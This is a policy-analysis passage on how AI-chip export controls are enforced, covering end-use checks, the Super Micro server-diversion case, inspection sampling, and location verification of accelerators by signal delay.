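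A smuggler who declares AI chips as computer parts will not apply for a permit. Malaysia's permit rule is still useful because a Malaysian officer who finds H100s bound for Hong Kong can now hold them under Malaysian law, without having to enforce an American one. Hong Kong's government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions, so a foreign government has little chance of stopping a shipment once it reaches the city.

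Singapore has taken a narrower approach. Its law on strategic goods follows lists agreed among many countries, and ministers have said Singapore is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral controls. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about the end user of servers they obtained. The home affairs minister said the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. The case involved transactions of about $390 million. After the American licence rule of November 2026, Singapore's ministries said that they would act against anyone who broke Singapore's laws and that they were discussing "trusted access" for local companies (AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026)).

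Taiwan licenses exports of strategic technology and in June 2025 added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, but its prosecutors relied largely on charges of forgery and breach of trust in the Keelung case. These charges, like the fraud charges in Singapore, punish people for lying to the seller, so they are useful where export law has gaps. They would be harder to bring if the seller knew the real destination.

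Thailand has had a law on goods with military uses since 2019, aimed mainly at weapons of mass destruction. An industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) said that data centres there will have to find out who owns their customers and whether those customers pass computing capacity to others. Customs officers cannot help with that because no goods cross a border. Malaysia faced the same problem in June 2025, when its trade ministry began checking a report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data. According to Fortune (2025), the engineers planned to build AI models on Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres and take the models home.

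## Inspections after delivery

Customs officers see a server for a few hours at most before it goes into a warehouse or a data centre. Someone has to visit the site to find out whether it stayed with the buyer named in the papers. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. The State Department and the Pentagon make similar checks on exported weapons, and auditors have found serious gaps in these programmes.

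### How BIS checks an end user

BIS officers sometimes visit a proposed buyer before the bureau grants a licence, to confirm that the company exists and could plausibly use the goods. Far more often they go after delivery and look for the goods themselves. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how the work is divided. Specialists choose targets from shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports, and export control officers make the visits. The specialist then recommends one of three ratings:

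| Rating | Meaning | Required follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer has the goods and uses them as promised | None |
| Unfavourable | Signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | Watch list and an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish, for example because the buyer refused entry or had vanished | Watch list |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025. Officers posted to American embassies and consulates made about 88% of them. There were only 11 such officers in 2025, according to a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki. That is nearly 150 checks per officer, or about three a week, often across several countries. If posting an officer abroad costs around $500,000 a year, each check costs roughly $3,400.

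Staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to help American companies sell abroad, carry out some of the other checks. GAO found that BIS had given them no guidance on qualifications or impartiality. That review concerned firearms, but the same conflict of interest would arise with servers. An official who has helped an American server builder find customers in Malaysia has little reason to inspect those customers closely.

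BIS's small budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, growing by $97 million, according to GAO. That put it at about $190 million in 2024, when BIS had 585 funded positions. Much of the recent growth paid for controls on Russia and a new office dealing with communications equipment. The $450 million request for fiscal 2027 would more than double the 2024 budget, but GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

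### What host governments allow

An American officer has no legal powers in Malaysia or China, so the host government has to tolerate the visit and the company has to let the officer in. BIS can make access a condition of a licence, but it can only punish a refusal by withholding future goods.

China has limited US inspections for decades. Under a 2004 understanding with the United States, the Chinese commerce ministry arranges each visit and sends its own officials along, so inspectors cannot arrive unannounced. The ministry also left many requests unanswered. On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company due to be checked on its Unverified List, which removes some trading privileges. If the check was still blocked after another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List.

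The inspector general counted 62 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the announcement. The end of China's pandemic travel restrictions must explain some of the increase. The threat probably helped too, by giving Chinese companies a reason to press their own ministry for a visit. The number fell to 174 in 2024.

Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for these checks, out of 9.3 million exports, or about one in 14,600. Most exports are harmless goods that need no licence, so the low ratio is less worrying than how BIS handled the checks it selected. The auditors found 99 of the 642 still open in its case system, and officers had never made 23 of those visits.

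Specialists had left the other 76 unresolved for months or years, although BIS guidance gives them five to ten days to submit results. Thirteen involved Chinese companies that had bad results but were missing from the watch list, so their next orders might have gone through without extra scrutiny. The case system cannot send reminders, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the China audit's recommendations. A separate report on Russia and Belarus by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check.

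### Checking every fast computer, 1998

Congress once tried to make these visits compulsory. In the mid-1990s, American computers were found at two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and at a military institute in the Chinese city of Changsha. Congress responded in late 1997 by ordering the Commerce Department to visit every computer that American companies exported to about 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia, if the computer ran above a set speed.

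In the first year, companies exported about 390 such machines, and officials completed checks on just over 100. Many of the unchecked computers were in China, which had refused all inspection visits until June 1998. It signed an agreement that month, but a House committee complained in 1999 that China treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that a Chinese ministry carry out any check. American officials could attend only by invitation, and China allowed no visit more than six months after a computer arrived.

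GAO also pointed out that a visit can confirm where a computer is but not what people do with it. The speed threshold became outdated too. By the autumn of 1999 a new Apple desktop exceeded it, a fact Apple advertised. The US government raised the threshold repeatedly, from 2 billion operations a second to 190 billion by 2002.

The requirement to visit every machine left a small staff inspecting a growing number of ordinary computers, while the country of most concern could still refuse visits. The same would happen with accelerators if Congress required a visit to every data centre.

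### Blue Lantern

The State Department licenses weapons exports and checks some of them through its Blue Lantern programme. It receives tens of thousands of licence applications a year and makes a few hundred checks. More than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The share fell to under a third in 2025, according to the same firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

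These rates are a poor guide to arms exports in general, because officials pick the cases that already look suspicious. An unfavourable result does not necessarily mean that anyone diverted a weapon. Often the result is unfavourable because the named buyer knows nothing about the order, or because a middleman was not listed on the licence.

Blue Lantern officers visit buyers before licensing, between licensing and shipment, and after delivery. BIS does the great majority of its checks after delivery, and only 54 of its 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, or 3%, came before a licence. Early visits are more useful for accelerators because an officer who finds an empty office can still stop the sale. If the servers are missing after delivery, officers have to look for them in China. Since November 2026, a licence application for Malaysia or Thailand can trigger an early visit.

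### Serial numbers on missiles

The Pentagon goes further for a short list of sensitive items, including shoulder-fired Stinger missiles, Javelin anti-tank missiles and night-vision goggles. Its staff are supposed to check each item by serial number within 90 days of delivery and then once a year.

In Afghanistan the results depended heavily on how early the records began. GAO reported in 2009 that the military had no complete records for about 87,000 of the 242,000 weapons it had bought for Afghan forces. Officials had also handed out 2,410 night-vision devices without proper controls, but they later accounted for all but about ten. The counting stopped when the Taliban took power in August 2021.

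The war in Ukraine made the rules unworkable. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that serial-number counts were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of listed items sent there, or 59%. The embassy had too few staff, they could not travel to the front, and the database had gaps. The inspector general did not investigate whether anyone had diverted the weapons, and the overdue counts do not show that any were missing. By then the Pentagon had given Ukrainian troops barcode scanners so that they could report serial numbers themselves. Self-reporting is sensible with an ally who wants more missiles, but a smuggler could scan copied barcodes and report that nothing was missing.

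### The Super Micro servers

The most detailed account of a failed check on accelerators comes from the case against three men linked to Super Micro, whose charges prosecutors in Manhattan announced on 19 March 2026. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

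According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a South-East Asian company (Company-1 in the indictment) to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth, more than twice BIS's budget for 2024, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, just before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

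By the last quarter of fiscal 2024, Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. The first obstacle was Super Micro's own compliance team, which put holds on shipments and started audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

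The staff had to contend with Liaw, one of the company's founders. He had resigned all his positions in 2018 after an internal investigation related to the company's accounting, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*).

Super Micro's auditors then went to inspect the servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real ones were already in China and the group had filled rented warehouses with thousands of "dummies", non-working replicas. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* the allegation that one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun sent photographs and videos of the dummies.

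In December 2025 the Commerce Department arranged its own post-shipment check. On 18 December, the day before the check, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking dummies in a warehouse. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked everything in Super Micro packaging. Prosecutors allege that Sun also posed as an assistant from a law firm representing Company-1 and answered the officers' questions. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it worked. BIS may already have been suspicious, since charges followed within three months.

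| Check | What it relied on | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's compliance review | Orders, leases and written answers | The leases were allegedly false, and insiders were vouching for the buyer |
| Super Micro's audit, August 2025 | A count of servers, with photographs and videos from Sun | The machines did not work, and an auditor was not there |
| Commerce Department visit, December 2025 | Labels, serial numbers and the word of people on site | The stickers were a day old, and the "assistant" was the fixer |

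Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, perhaps because it became public later. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and he is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

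Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Because of Sun's plea, the account of his own part is much better supported than the allegations against the other two.

Anyone could have had doubts without opening a box. At $300,000 to $500,000 each, $2.5 billion buys between 5,000 and 8,300 servers, which would draw at least 50 to 80 megawatts. As with the Thai order, someone could have asked whether the buyer had that much power. Rows of boxed servers are also suspicious in themselves, because a company that has paid so much for hardware that ages in a few years has a strong reason to plug it in.

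Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should ask in advance for the names and credentials of everyone who will meet them, and check these on arrival. They also recommend checking the labels for signs of tampering and confirming that the equipment runs. Once it is running, inspectors can also verify the identity of recent chips.

### How many servers to test

Testing a server takes longer than reading its sticker, so inspectors can test only a sample. Suppose a company should have N chips, D of them are missing or fake, and an inspector tests n chosen at random. The chance that the sample misses the first bad chip is 1 − n/N. If it does, the chance that it also misses the next is 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on through all D. Multiplying these terms gives the chance of missing them all, which is called β. Replacing the slightly different denominators with their average, N −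 (D − 1)/2, makes the equation easy to solve:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

Nuclear inspectors use this approximation to plan their counts. With 10,000 chips and a 5% risk of missing every bad one, it gives:

| Chips missing | Share of the total | Chips to test |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | 1% | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

At five minutes a chip, an inspector could test 59 in an afternoon, but 2,590 would take more than five working weeks. Failing to detect a small loss matters less for accelerators than for bomb material. Ten chips are worth about $300,000 and would hardly matter to a Chinese laboratory, whereas a few missing canisters of plutonium could make a weapon. However, smugglers can exploit the difficulty of detecting small losses by taking only a few chips from each of many sites.

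The number of tests needed barely depends on the size of the site. If 5% of 100,000 chips are missing, 59 tests are still enough. A country with a register of every chip could therefore sample across all its data centres, though an inspector would have to travel to dozens of buildings.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every fake. An inspector who spots only half of them needs about 119 tests instead of 59. One who only reads stickers will spot none if the stickers are well copied, and counting all 2,107 servers in August 2025 would not have helped. Switching on five of those servers at random would have been quick and, if even half of them had been dummies, would have given a 97% chance of finding at least one.

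The inspector also has to choose the sample. A host who picks which racks to open, or who knows the list a week ahead, can make sure the chips in those racks are there.

### Surprise visits and cameras

Surprise inspections prevent that kind of preparation, which makes a small sample more reliable. But surprise would not have been enough against Company-1, which had dummies in its warehouse months before the Commerce Department came and needed only an evening to put the stickers on. Surprise works better at a data centre whose operator says it is running, because nobody can install thousands of working servers overnight.

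BIS could make admitting inspectors at 24 hours' notice a condition of the licences that Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need. Host governments might object to American officers arriving at such short notice, though many have accepted short-notice visits from nuclear inspectors. The Chip Security Act, as a House committee passed it in March 2026, lists "periodic on-site audits" as one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not require visits to be random or at short notice. The word does not rule out either, so the department could still require both in its rules.

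Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways of finding out where chips are:

| Method | Their rating | Main cost | How a smuggler might beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in person | High | Officers' time and travel | Dummies, if nobody switches them on |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Secure equipment at every site | Fake video, or moving servers out of view |
| Live video walkthrough | Medium | A few hours of staff time | Fake video, or filming a different building |
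| Return of random chips | High | Storage and trained staff at embassies, and downtime for the owner | Swapped serial numbers, or getting the chip back from China in time |

In the 1990s, UN inspectors installed fixed, remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. In a data centre, each camera would sign its footage with its own key and be visible to another camera, which would record anyone tampering with it.

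In a video walkthrough, an auditor in Washington asks an employee with a camera to open a particular rack or hold up a code chosen a moment earlier. A smuggler cannot answer these requests with a recording, but AI can now generate convincing video live. A less sophisticated smuggler could walk through a real data centre in Shenzhen and say it was in Johor. Sun's photographs in August 2025 amounted to a remote inspection in which the fixer chose the shots. Video is cheap enough to use often, but a visit prompted by other evidence should go ahead even if the video shows nothing wrong.

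### Calling chips back

Fist and Grunewald's 2023 paper on a chip registry also proposed having owners ship chips for inspection instead of having inspectors visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from the registry and order the owners to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, by a courier such as DHL or FedEx. Staff there would examine each chip and send it back. A missing or late chip would lead to a visit.

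If 1% of a country's chips were missing, about 300 random requests would give a 95% chance of catching at least one missing chip, however many chips the country had. Courier fees and insurance might come to a few hundred dollars per request. The burden on owners would also be modest, because data centres already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could lend spares while it held the originals.

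Most smugglers would find the deadline hard to meet because they have usually sold the chip. To get it back, a smuggler would have to find the buyer, persuade them to take it out of a working server, and do this again for each request. Smugglers who rent out chips they still own in China would find it much easier, since they could fly a single card from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur in four hours.

An owner could also claim that a requested chip had burned out. BIS would have to insist on receiving the dead chip and compare the frequency of such claims with normal failure rates. Embassy staff would need to switch chips on to detect a genuine chip marked with another chip's number, and few embassies have the equipment. Chips in Nvidia's newest racks would be harder to inspect because they share liquid cooling, so removing one can interrupt many others. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with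 a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS would need the register before inspections could begin.

### Private auditors

BIS could get more inspections done by using accredited auditors, an approach Avellar and Grunewald favour. The auditors would visit data centres, direct video walkthroughs and check sellers' paperwork, and the companies would pay. An auditing firm with an office in Kuala Lumpur could reach a site in Johor faster than an officer covering several countries, and could hire technicians who can recognise a working server.

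One danger is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. Super Micro's compliance auditor allegedly accepted the buyer's hospitality. Gerut recounts that Ernst & Young, which audited Super Micro's accounts, resigned in October 2024 because it could no longer rely on what management told it. Super Micro found another firm within weeks, and a special committee of one board member concluded that the facts did not support the resignation. That dispute was about accounts and governance, not smuggling, but an auditor's objections put little pressure on a company that can replace it so quickly.

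Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment around 2010, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

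BIS could copy this by charging licence holders a fee, assigning auditors by lottery and having its own officers repeat some of the audits. The 1,840 checks it now makes each year would be enough to repeat one in ten of about 18,000 private audits. An auditor who accepted hospitality from a company would then risk BIS officers visiting the same warehouse a week later.

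## Accelerators that confirm their own location

Even an honest auditor sees a data centre only on the day of the visit. An accelerator that is running and connected to a network could confirm its approximate location every day without an inspection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended locating a chip by timing how long it takes to answer a trusted computer. Nvidia has since built software that does this, and Congress may soon require exporters to use it or something similar.

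### How a delay limits the distance

The method relies on attestation, a cryptographic proof of which chip is responding. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip at the factory and keeps a matching public key on record. The chip can sign a message with its secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip. Nvidia has built such keys into its data-centre accelerators since at least the H100, partly so that customers who rent chips can check that the chips are genuine. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising a chip by small differences in its hardware instead. The prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

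Delay-based location verification combines attestation with a stopwatch:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature. A recording of an earlier reply would fail, because the number is new each time.
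4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and they have to go there and back:

greatest distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a landmark in Kuala Lumpur cannot receive a reply from a chip there in under about 25 ms. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,900 km away, so any reply in under 19 ms rules out China. A chip in Johor, 300 km from the landmark, should easily reply within that time.

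| Fastest round trip | Greatest possible distance | What a landmark in Kuala Lumpur can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is on the Malay Peninsula or the nearest coast of Sumatra |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is not in China |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | The chip could be in Hainan but not in Shenzhen |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | The chip could be next door or almost anywhere in China |

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and every router adds a little time. The landmark also has to count the chip's signing time as travel time, so 5 ms of signing adds 500 km to the limit. Ordinary network problems only lengthen the delay, so a landmark can send many challenges over a day and use the fastest reply. With several landmarks, the chip has to lie inside every circle, which narrows the area further.

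The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. This is too coarse to tell a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Johor Bahru, but good enough to tell Malaysia from China. Vietnam is harder to tell from China because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 ms to rule out China, so the Vietnamese data centres would need landmarks close by.

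Avellar and Grunewald accept that a capable adversary can attack the measurement, so even a short delay is strong evidence rather than proof.

### Slow answers and silence

The check can confirm that a chip is near a landmark but can't confirm that it is far away, because replies can be slow for other reasons. A reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur may go through Singapore, queue behind other traffic or wait while the chip finishes another task. If it takes 60 ms, the chip may be in Beijing, or it may be near the landmark on a congested network. A slow reply is therefore a reason to repeat the check at another hour and from another landmark before accusing anyone.

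Chips that are switched off or in transit cannot respond to a location check, so when a server is crated and shipped from Singapore to Hong Kong, the first sign of trouble is that it stops responding. American officials have used separate devices to track goods in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that they hid location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to go to China. A hidden tracker can lead agents to a warehouse, but only if they put it in the right shipment.

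A smuggled chip in China will probably never respond to a location check, because its new owner has no reason to connect it to a landmark server run by Americans. A failure to respond will therefore be the most common sign of diversion, but it also has many innocent causes. Servers may be in storage, away for repair or disconnected from their network, and banks and armed forces often deliberately keep their computers off the internet.

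The number of chips that stop responding, and who owns them, help to separate these cases. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, a company with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, or fewer than one a week. If 500 of its chips stop responding in the same week, hardware faults can't be the reason, but a network failure or a move to a new building could be.

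The rules for chips that don't respond should escalate in steps. Each chip would have to respond for the first time within a fixed period after delivery, perhaps 60 days. The owner of a chip that doesn't respond would then have a few days to explain, by serial number, where it is. If the owner says that 10,000 chips are in storage, BIS could choose 59 of them at random and ask the owner to connect them. As with an inspection, that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 5% are missing. Owners can't run liquid-cooled racks in an ordinary warehouse, so BIS would have to send someone to check those. The seller should also hold back further deliveries until the owner has accounted for the chips that didn't respond. Avellar and Grunewald likewise propose using delay checks first, then video or a visit when something looks wrong.

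These rules would have sped up detection in the Super Micro case, in which the auditors did not visit until August 2025. Under a 60-day rule, thousands of chips with the same registered owner, allegedly shipped to China by mid-May, would have been overdue for a location check by mid-July. The auditors would also have known the serial numbers of the chips to switch on.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) gives the example of an accelerator in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A landmark's measurements would be the same in both cases. The November 2026 rule on remote access therefore needs customer records, and a perfect location system would not reduce that need.

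### Choosing between methods

GPS signals are too weak to reach racks deep inside a building, and the chips have no GPS receivers. IAPS judged GPS far more precise than delay measurements but easier to falsify, and thought delay measurements were still precise enough for export controls.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET. He and two colleagues compared five groups of methods for checking where chips are: visits, mailing chips to an inspector, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS and delay checks. They found that only visits and delay checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

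The CSET researchers rejected checking chips by post as insecure, while Avellar and Grunewald gave random return requests their highest rating for effectiveness. The two views differ less than they seem to, because returned chips are a secure check only if embassy staff can switch them on and test their keys. If staff lack the equipment to do this, CSET's view is the safer one.

The CSET team also simulated more than ten million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as visits in every scenario. That makes sense, since a landmark can check one more chip for almost nothing and a visit costs thousands of dollars. But somebody still has to find out in person why a chip has stopped replying, and Feldgoise describes visits as a useful supplement for this.

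### The prototype and the cost

Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype of location verification on the older H100, which they call rudimentary. Testing a few chips with willing owners is much easier than running a system across thousands of data centres, many with strict firewalls, but the prototype shows that the H100's built-in keys are good enough for the purpose.

By one estimate, developing the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, would cost under $1 million, and a network of landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS had earlier estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, presumably with far fewer landmarks. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 42 eight-H100 servers. Following up alerts would cost extra. BIS spends roughly $3,400 on an end-use check, so 1,000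 extra visits a year would add $3.4 million, and BIS would need about seven more officers to make them at the current pace.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. Customers install it to monitor the health, temperature and power use of their accelerators, and it can also estimate a chip's location from the time its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Installation was optional, so smugglers could avoid the location check by not installing the software.

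That began to change in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning companies outside the US whose main business is renting out accelerators. Customers would use it to verify their chips' identity and location in BIS audits.

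Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported, according to customs records, and probably around half of one per cent of the world's stock. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of the chips covered and no penalty for operators that refuse. The software's attestation reportedly works only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. It would therefore have missed the H100s and H200s in the Houston case, as well as all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, which were A100s, H100s and H200s.

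The requirement also leaves out some of the most important buyers. The company at the centre of the Super Micro case ordered servers as if for its own use, and Janford, the front company in Tampa, was a reseller. Neither was clearly a foreign company that rents out computing power. The requirement would have covered Megaspeed, and if it had applied from the start, Nvidia would have known months earlier whether the 50,000 missing chips were running somewhere in Malaysia or Indonesia.

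Nvidia would be checking its own customers, as it did at Megaspeed. BIS would see the results only at an audit, unless Nvidia agrees to share more. It would be better for someone else to run some of the landmarks, or at least for BIS to receive a list of chips that don't respond at the same time as the company that sold them.

### Machine tools that stop when someone moves them

Japanese manufacturers have long sold machine tools that can detect their own diversion. These computer-controlled machines cut metal, and one that makes turbine blades can often make missile or centrifuge parts too. In 1987 the Japanese public learned that Toshiba Machine had used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union machines for shaping submarine propellers, and the scandal damaged relations with the United States. In the 2000s several Japanese makers began fitting exported machines with sensors that detect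 movement to a new location. If a machine is moved, its controller keeps it from running until the maker or its dealer unlocks it.

To get the machine back in service, its owner has to tell the maker where it is and who has it. The maker therefore learns of many resales it would otherwise miss, and it can refuse to unlock a machine in the wrong place. The sensor works without a network or a landmark. Honest customers tolerate the sensor because a machine weighing several tonnes rarely moves, and servers rarely move either.

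Nobody has published figures on how many diversions the sensors stopped. Investigators have found Japanese machine tools in Russian arms factories since 2022, but some were older models, and outsiders can't tell how many had a working sensor. The precedent mainly shows that manufacturers can build such a device into an expensive export and still sell it. A machine tool stops working when it detects a move, whereas under the accelerator proposals a chip that fails a location check would keep working.

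### Phone locks and the trade in stolen phones

The data on Apple's Activation Lock are much better. Since September 2013, an iPhone whose owner has switched on the tracking feature cannot be set up for anyone else without the owner's password, even after someone has wiped it. In the following year, iPhone thefts fell by about 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London, according to the prosecutors and officials who had campaigned for such locks. Thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no comparable lock at first, rose in all three cities during the first months. This suggests that the lock caused much of the fall, although some thieves evidently switched to stealing other brands.

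The fall did not last in London, where thieves took about 80,000 phones in 2024, up from 64,000 the year before. The Metropolitan Police estimates that about three-quarters of phones stolen in Britain go abroad, and more than a quarter end up in mainland China or Hong Kong. Dealers in Shenzhen sell locked phones for parts, since the screen and camera are still good. Phones snatched while unlocked can be worth far more. British networks block stolen handsets, but most foreign networks do not use the British blocklist.

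On Christmas Eve 2024 the owner of a stolen phone tracked it to a warehouse near Heathrow airport, where staff found it in a box with almost 900 others, bound for Hong Kong. Detectives traced the consignment to a gang that they suspect of sending up to 40,000 phones to China in a year. One phone's location signal exposed a whole shipment, and a single server that fails to report its location could similarly lead BIS to a dishonest reseller. But a crated accelerator could not report its location in transit, because it lacks a phone's battery and mobile connection.

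Apple's Activation Lock works because a phone has to contact Apple's servers before a new owner can use it, whereas an accelerator can run for years without contacting Nvidia. A Chinese buyer who keeps a smuggled chip from contacting landmark servers loses nothing except perhaps some software updates and support, so smuggled chips are unlikely to fall in price the way locked phones do. Location checks can deter smugglers only by raising the odds that someone catches the reseller.

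### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the original version would have required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export, and exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

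A House draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the original deadline from 180 days after enactment to one year. It lists four kinds of mechanism:

| Mechanism in the July 2025 draft | What it would rely on |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | Inspectors at the end user's approved location |
| Periodic certification by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary | The company's own statement, if Commerce accepts that it keeps secure and continuous control of the chips |
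| Ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server | Delay measurements, using secure software or firmware |
| Other methods that Commerce approves | Proof of location "with significant confidence" |

The Commerce Department would not have to choose delay checks, and American cloud companies might never need them. Letting American companies certify their own chips is defensible, because firms with large businesses at home have a lot to lose. But it resembles the American exemption in the November 2026 rule, and it would give smugglers another reason to use an American company's name.

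The committee version of March 2026 is looser in one respect. As quoted by Rehman, it requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, but only "to the maximum extent practicable", a standard that exporters could dispute at length. Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline, and notes that the department could act sooner. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, another 480,000 H100-equivalents would reach China in that year. The July 2025 draft gave the department the same year to study stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more years to require them. If a bill with that schedule were signed this December, the stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2029, when today's chips will be close to obsolete.

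The duty to notify might matter sooner. The July 2025 draft would require anyone with an export licence or other authorization to promptly tell the head of BIS if they obtain credible information that a chip is not at the place given in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or its location check. This would fill part of the gap in the current reporting rules.

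The draft ties the duty to people who have an authorization, so a reseller who never applied for one might not be covered. Sales to Malaysia and Singapore generally needed no licence until the November rule, so the duty would have missed many of the transactions in the known cases, though it should cover far more such sales now. The department would also have to decide whether a chip's failure to respond counts as credible information. If it does not, a seller could watch hundreds of a customer's chips drop off the network without having to report it.

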